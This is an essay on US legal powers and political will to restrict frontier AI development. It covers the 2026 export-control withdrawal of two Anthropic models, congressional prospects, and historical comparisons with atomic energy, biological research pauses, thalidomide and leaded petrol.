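While Congress was considering the draft, the Commerce Department took two models off the market without a new law. The dispute began when Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei refused because he thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models. On 12 June the department imposed export controls on both.

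Formally, export controls restrict foreigners' access to American technology. Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users and foreign employees in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let federal agencies, national laboratories and about 100 vetted American companies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that the department could reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

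The department's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without writing a public rule, as it did in 2022 when it stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. The law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. This helps explain how officials could act so quickly.

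The law is harder to apply to a chatbot. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department has said that letting a foreign customer use computing services over the internet is not in itself an export. An American could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, so a judge might have doubted that the controls were really about exports. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued. No court is known to have ruled on the controls before the department lifted them. Garekar explains that officials relied on export law because the United States had no safety law specifically for AI.

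The June case is strong evidence that the executive branch can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that it can stop training. If a company trained a model in the United States and let only American citizens and permanent residents work with it, there might be no export to control. The rules do treat giving controlled technology to other foreign nationals inside the country as an export, so officials could make it hard for many of a laboratory's researchers to do their jobs. That would be a clumsy way to regulate AGI, and it would slow the company rather than stop it, because the rest of its staff could carry on.

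### Other powers and the constitutional objections

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and direct materials and facilities to national defence. President Biden used its information-gathering power to require companies to report large training runs. But Congress wrote the act to help the government get things produced, and no president has used it to stop AI development. A lawyer might argue that a president could also use it to direct chips or data centres away from an AGI programme, but this would be an ambitious reading of the act.

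Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets a president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It might apply to an AI laboratory's foreign investors or customers, but it fits much less well if the danger is a model that Americans are training in the United States.

Courts have sometimes blocked presidents and agencies that exceeded their powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance. An order to stop training frontier models would probably be such a decision, so officials who doubt that they have the authority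 to issue one may well be right.

Congress has far more room to act. It can regulate interstate commerce, and a company that trains a model for sale across the country is clearly engaged in it. The main objection to a new law would be that it restricts free speech, because some courts have treated computer code as speech. That objection is strongest against a ban on publishing open models and weaker against a limit on training, which is more like a rule about what a factory may do. Companies could also argue that an emergency order denied them a fair hearing. The FRONTIER Act's July text partly addresses this by letting a developer ask for a hearing within ten days and requiring a decision within 30 days of the request.

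A new law could also remove existing powers. The July text would have made its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, except against models below the bill's threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft Anthropic circulated in October could also make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Companies would benefit from clear rules, since Anthropic had little warning in June and no published standard to meet, but a president willing to improvise would have less freedom to act.

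### Inability or choice

Other governments' records count against the idea that veto points are the main obstacle. The EU's AI Act needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. It took more than three years to pass, but it gives the EU power over frontier models. Britain's government has a large majority in the House of Commons and could probably pass the law it promised in 2024, yet it has not introduced a bill. China's leaders face fewer formal obstacles than either and are not known to limit training. This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, because having few veto players makes change possible but doesn't make anyone want it. In Britain and China, the lack of limits on training therefore seems to be largely a choice.

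Congress can also move quickly. In March 2024 the House took eight days to pass a bill that would ban the video app TikTok unless it was sold, and President Biden signed a version of the bill the following month. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a free speech challenge to the law. President Trump then declined to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale, so even a clear law passed by large majorities may have little effect if the president doesn't want to enforce it.

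In 2026, it is hard to tell how much of Congress's inaction on AI comes from inability and how much from choice. The 60-vote rule and the dispute over preemption are real obstacles that well-meaning members can't remove alone. But House leaders chose to let their members go home in September without a vote. Schiff, who has more reason than most to blame Republican leaders, also blamed his colleagues' lack of preparation, writing in Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that he wasn't sure everyone in Congress had been learning about the danger.

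The White House's position looks more like a choice. It withdrew two models ten days after issuing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was considering an independent regulator to vet models, but in September it settled for the voluntary Accord. It probably lacks clear authority to stop domestic training, yet it is not known to have asked Congress for any. The institutional explanation would be much more convincing if the White House had asked for that power and Congress had refused.

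### What changes in January 2027

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a Republican speaker can no longer keep an AI bill off the House floor. A bill that every Democratic senator supports will need four Republican votes to reach 60.

President Trump can still veto the bill. To override him, Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would have to find 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In the earlier example, the president would still accept nothing stricter than 2. The new leaders could send him a bill at 5 and make him reject it in public, which might hurt his party, or they could settle for a bill at 2.

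Democrats will also have to agree on who writes the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Senators haven't decided whether to create a new committee. A special panel could save a bill from passing through several committees, but the panel would need the cooperation of the members who would lose influence to it.

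Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill. This has worked against Trump's wishes before. In December 2020 he vetoed that year's defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Even if no AI bill passes, committees could subpoena the companies' records of training runs and safety incidents without the president's signature.

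## Technologies that governments did restrict, and when

Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress banned private companies from producing the materials for an atomic bomb, even though it had committees, filibusters and lobbyists then too. American officials have also restrained three lines of biological research that had not, as far as anyone knew, hurt the public. They passed strict rules on medicines and leaded petrol only after people had suffered. Comparing these cases is one way to test the explanations for why governments have not restricted AGI companies.

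### Atomic energy, 1946

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it illegal for anyone but the government to own a plant that could produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. All such material became the property of a new Atomic Energy Commission. Companies needed a licence to trade in mined uranium, and anyone who leaked atomic secrets to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Private researchers could continue, but only with amounts too small for a weapon.

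In the opening section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress wrote that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that it would have to revise the law from time to time. Congress listed the materials it knew about and let the Atomic Energy Commission add others. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act is less flexible because officials could not lower its computing-power threshold.

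The main dispute was over who in government should be in charge. Many scientists who had built the bomb opposed an earlier bill because it might have left the army in control and punished them for sharing research. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they formed a federation and won the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters, and President Truman dropped the bill. In a February 1946 letter published by the Truman Library, he wrote that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own these materials.

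Patent owners had the most to lose. Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* describes a bitter fight over a section that cancelled patents on producing bomb material. At one stage the House of Representatives, which had voted for the death penalty for leaks, replaced this section with one that ignored secrecy. The National Association of Manufacturers and the American Bar Association also objected to the section, according to *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The Senate's version won, and the law promised owners compensation. The government could afford this because it had paid for nearly all the research and no atomic industry existed. By comparison, buying out OpenAI's investors could cost $1.4 trillion at the valuation the company was seeking in 2026.

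Congress lifted the ban on commercial use in 1954, after eight years. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the reversal mostly to officials' fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power. Companies could now build reactors under licence, and the commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. In 1955, commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would kill a great benefit to mankind. Walker and Wellock conclude that these competing duties gradually damaged the commission's credibility on safety.

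Atomic energy is only partly a case of early restriction. Congress acted before any company had caused harm, but the bomb had already killed more than 100,000 people. The essay in Just Security points out that AI has produced no comparably visceral evidence of its destructive power.

### Three pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria or viruses might escape from a laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford adopted a voluntary moratorium, but rapid advances elsewhere soon overtook it, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In July 1974 a committee of leading scientists asked researchers worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment, which *Trust in Science* describes as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to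 DNA that copies itself.

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reports that every researcher complied with the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, including those who thought the danger exaggerated. In February 1975, an international meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures that depended on the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these measures into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, but most private firms also followed them, partly to avoid the stricter laws that members of Congress were proposing.

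The scientists who asked for the pause risked losing time and discoveries to competitors, but few had a business to protect, since Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, opened only in 1976. The public was uneasy. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 New York Times article that linked the research to "armies of obedient slaves". NIH began to relax its guidelines within months, as evidence showed that the risks were smaller than many had feared. Herzog and Parson found no record of a hazardous incident in millions of experiments. The main pause lasted only about seven months, and officials loosened the rules once they knew more, though an opponent of AI restrictions could call the episode a false alarm.

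Human cloning provoked a faster response. In March 1997, ten days after scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. The biotechnology industry's trade group agreed at once but urged him to oppose hasty laws. A federal ethics commission then called human reproductive cloning morally unacceptable and recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years.

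In 1998 US senators considered a bill that would have made it a crime to create a human embryo with the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep, even for medical research. Drug companies, medical organisations and researchers campaigned against the bill, and a filibuster stopped it. Later federal bills also failed. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over any attempt to clone a person, and several states and many other countries passed bans. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, though the medical risks and the lack of customers may explain this more than the laws do.

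The same industry accepted a limit on cloning babies, for which it had no commercial plans, but helped defeat a limit on research it valued. Because both episodes involved the same technology and were less than a year apart, they are unusually good evidence that commercial interests affect which restrictions pass. But the second bill was also broader, and many scientists sincerely thought it would block useful medicine.

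The remaining biological case began in 2011, when two laboratories announced they had modified bird flu to spread between mammals. Such "gain-of-function" research gives an organism new abilities, in this case dangerous ones. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause for about a year. Herzog and Parson think the researchers mainly wanted to calm what they saw as unfounded fears while keeping control. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that self-policing by experts is never enough, and this episode supports that view better than the 1974 pause does.

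In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected only about two dozen experiments, but some virologists complained that it was broad enough to hamper routine vaccine work. Officials expected to write a new policy in about a year but took three, replacing the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

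In all three biological cases, federal officials relied mostly on their control of research money, and Congress passed no law to stop private companies from doing the same work. Controlling federal research money would be a weak way to restrict AGI companies, because investors and customers pay for their research.

### Two late cases: thalidomide and leaded petrol

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. She could do so under a 1938 law that Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

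Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over prices, but by the early summer of 1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. On 15 July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the US market. President Kennedy signed a stronger bill 87 days later, after both chambers had passed it with no votes against. Manufacturers now had to prove that new drugs worked, and they could no longer start selling a drug because the FDA had missed a deadline for objecting. The law left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices.

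The thalidomide scandal gave legislators a reason to pass the 1962 law, which was already before them as a bill. The law was not designed around thalidomide's dangers, since Kelsey had already kept the drug off the market under the old law. A serious AI accident might similarly give legislators a reason to pass one of the pending AI bills, whether or not that bill would have prevented the accident.

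Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, after engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York City banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades the industry paid for most of that research.

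The federal government began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after leaded petrol first went on sale. Better science helped, including evidence that small amounts of lead harmed children. Carmakers also came to need unleaded fuel for their customers, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they had begun fitting to meet limits on other pollutants.

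The pauses of 1925 and 1974 both ended after experts reviewed the danger. After 1974 a public agency kept studying the risks and revising the rules, but after 1926 the government left most of that work to companies that sold the product. If AI developers agreed to a pause, it would therefore matter a great deal who studied the danger during and after it.

### The six cases beside AGI

The entries below are rough judgements about conditions when each government was deciding what to do.

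| Technology | Concentrated commercial stake | Belief in a foreign rival | Easy to define | Visible victims | Public revulsion | Expert agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Small | Strong | Yes | Many, in Japan | Fear of another war | On control, but not on who should have it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Small | Weak | Fairly | None | Some | Mostly, on pausing |
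| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Very small | Weak | Yes, for cloned babies | None | Strong | Mostly |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Small | Weak | No | None | Some | No |
| Drug testing, 1962 | Large | Weak | Yes | Thousands, mostly abroad | Strong | On thalidomide |
| Leaded petrol, 1923–96 | Large | Weak | Yes | A few workers, then hard to identify | Weak for decades | Not for decades |
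| AGI, 2026 | Very large | Strong | No | Few | Worry more than revulsion | No |

The early and late cases differ most clearly in the size of the commercial stake. Officials restricted an activity early when few people expected to make money from it, and late when a large industry was already making money from it. This pattern fits both Olson's logic of organised interests and the explanation based on economic dependence. The six cases can't distinguish between the two, because a large industry has more money for lobbying and also gives officials more reason to protect it even without lobbying.

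Visible victims seem to matter most when an industry has a large stake in avoiding restrictions. Drug companies and lead producers both had strong reasons to resist, and legislators could easily define both products. But newspapers could print photographs of children harmed by thalidomide, whereas nobody could prove that leaded petrol had lowered a particular child's intelligence. AGI involves a very large industry stake and few visible victims, so in these two respects it is closest to leaded petrol.

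How hard a technology is to define explains little about when governments restricted it. Leaded petrol was among the easiest of the six technologies to define but took by far the longest to ban, while the 2014 pause went ahead despite complaints about its scope. Disagreement among experts helped the lead industry for decades, but it didn't prevent the 2014 pause.

Early warnings about these technologies came from people with little to sell. The biologists of 1974 also stopped their own experiments before asking for regulation, which made their warning hard to dismiss as publicity. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 petition did not ask their companies to stop, and some company leaders who have warned about AI would profit from it. These differences support the view that officials discount the companies' warnings partly because of who gives them.

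The cases give the race argument mixed support. American officials had the Soviet Union in mind both when they shut companies out of atomic energy in 1946 and when they let companies in in 1954. Rivalry can therefore lead a government to control companies tightly, as long as it still expects to win. Governments have also given up weapons despite having a rival. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. A treaty banning them took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, which is the kind of cheating that opponents of an AI agreement fear.

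### How far six cases can be trusted

A feature that has nothing to do with timing and applies to two of the six cases at random has a 1 in 15 chance of matching exactly the two late cases. With six unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is about a third. The neat division by commercial stake could therefore be luck, and the ratings themselves are debatable.

The effect of commercial stake is also hard to separate from other features of these cases. In most of the early cases, governments paid for much of the research, so officials could restrict it without a new law. An industry also tends to be small when a technology is new, as the Collingridge dilemma would lead us to expect, so finding small industries in early cases is partly circular. A small stake also isn't enough to make governments act. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, it had no products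 to protect, but no government restricted its efforts to build AGI. Disbelief in AGI explains that inaction better than lobbying does.

A longer list of technologies might produce a different pattern, and other writers have chosen different comparisons. RAND examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes many promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, even though others had thought their development inevitable.

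A large commercial stake does not always prevent early restriction, especially if much of the profit would go to foreign companies. Large agricultural companies wanted to sell genetically modified crops in Europe, and scientific reviews found that the risks were similar to those of ordinary crops. But in 1999 twelve EU countries announced that they would suspend new approvals until stricter rules were in place, and the next approval came only in 2004. Herzog and Parson attribute the opposition to distrust of agribusiness, moral objections, general anxiety about new technology, and the interests of some European farmers.

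The atomic case also shows that a government can strictly control companies without restraining the technology itself. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers tend to treat it as a cautionary tale. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the American stockpile grew from a handful of warheads in 1946 to more than 18,000 in 1960. A government that took AGI away from private companies for the same reasons might well try to build it faster.
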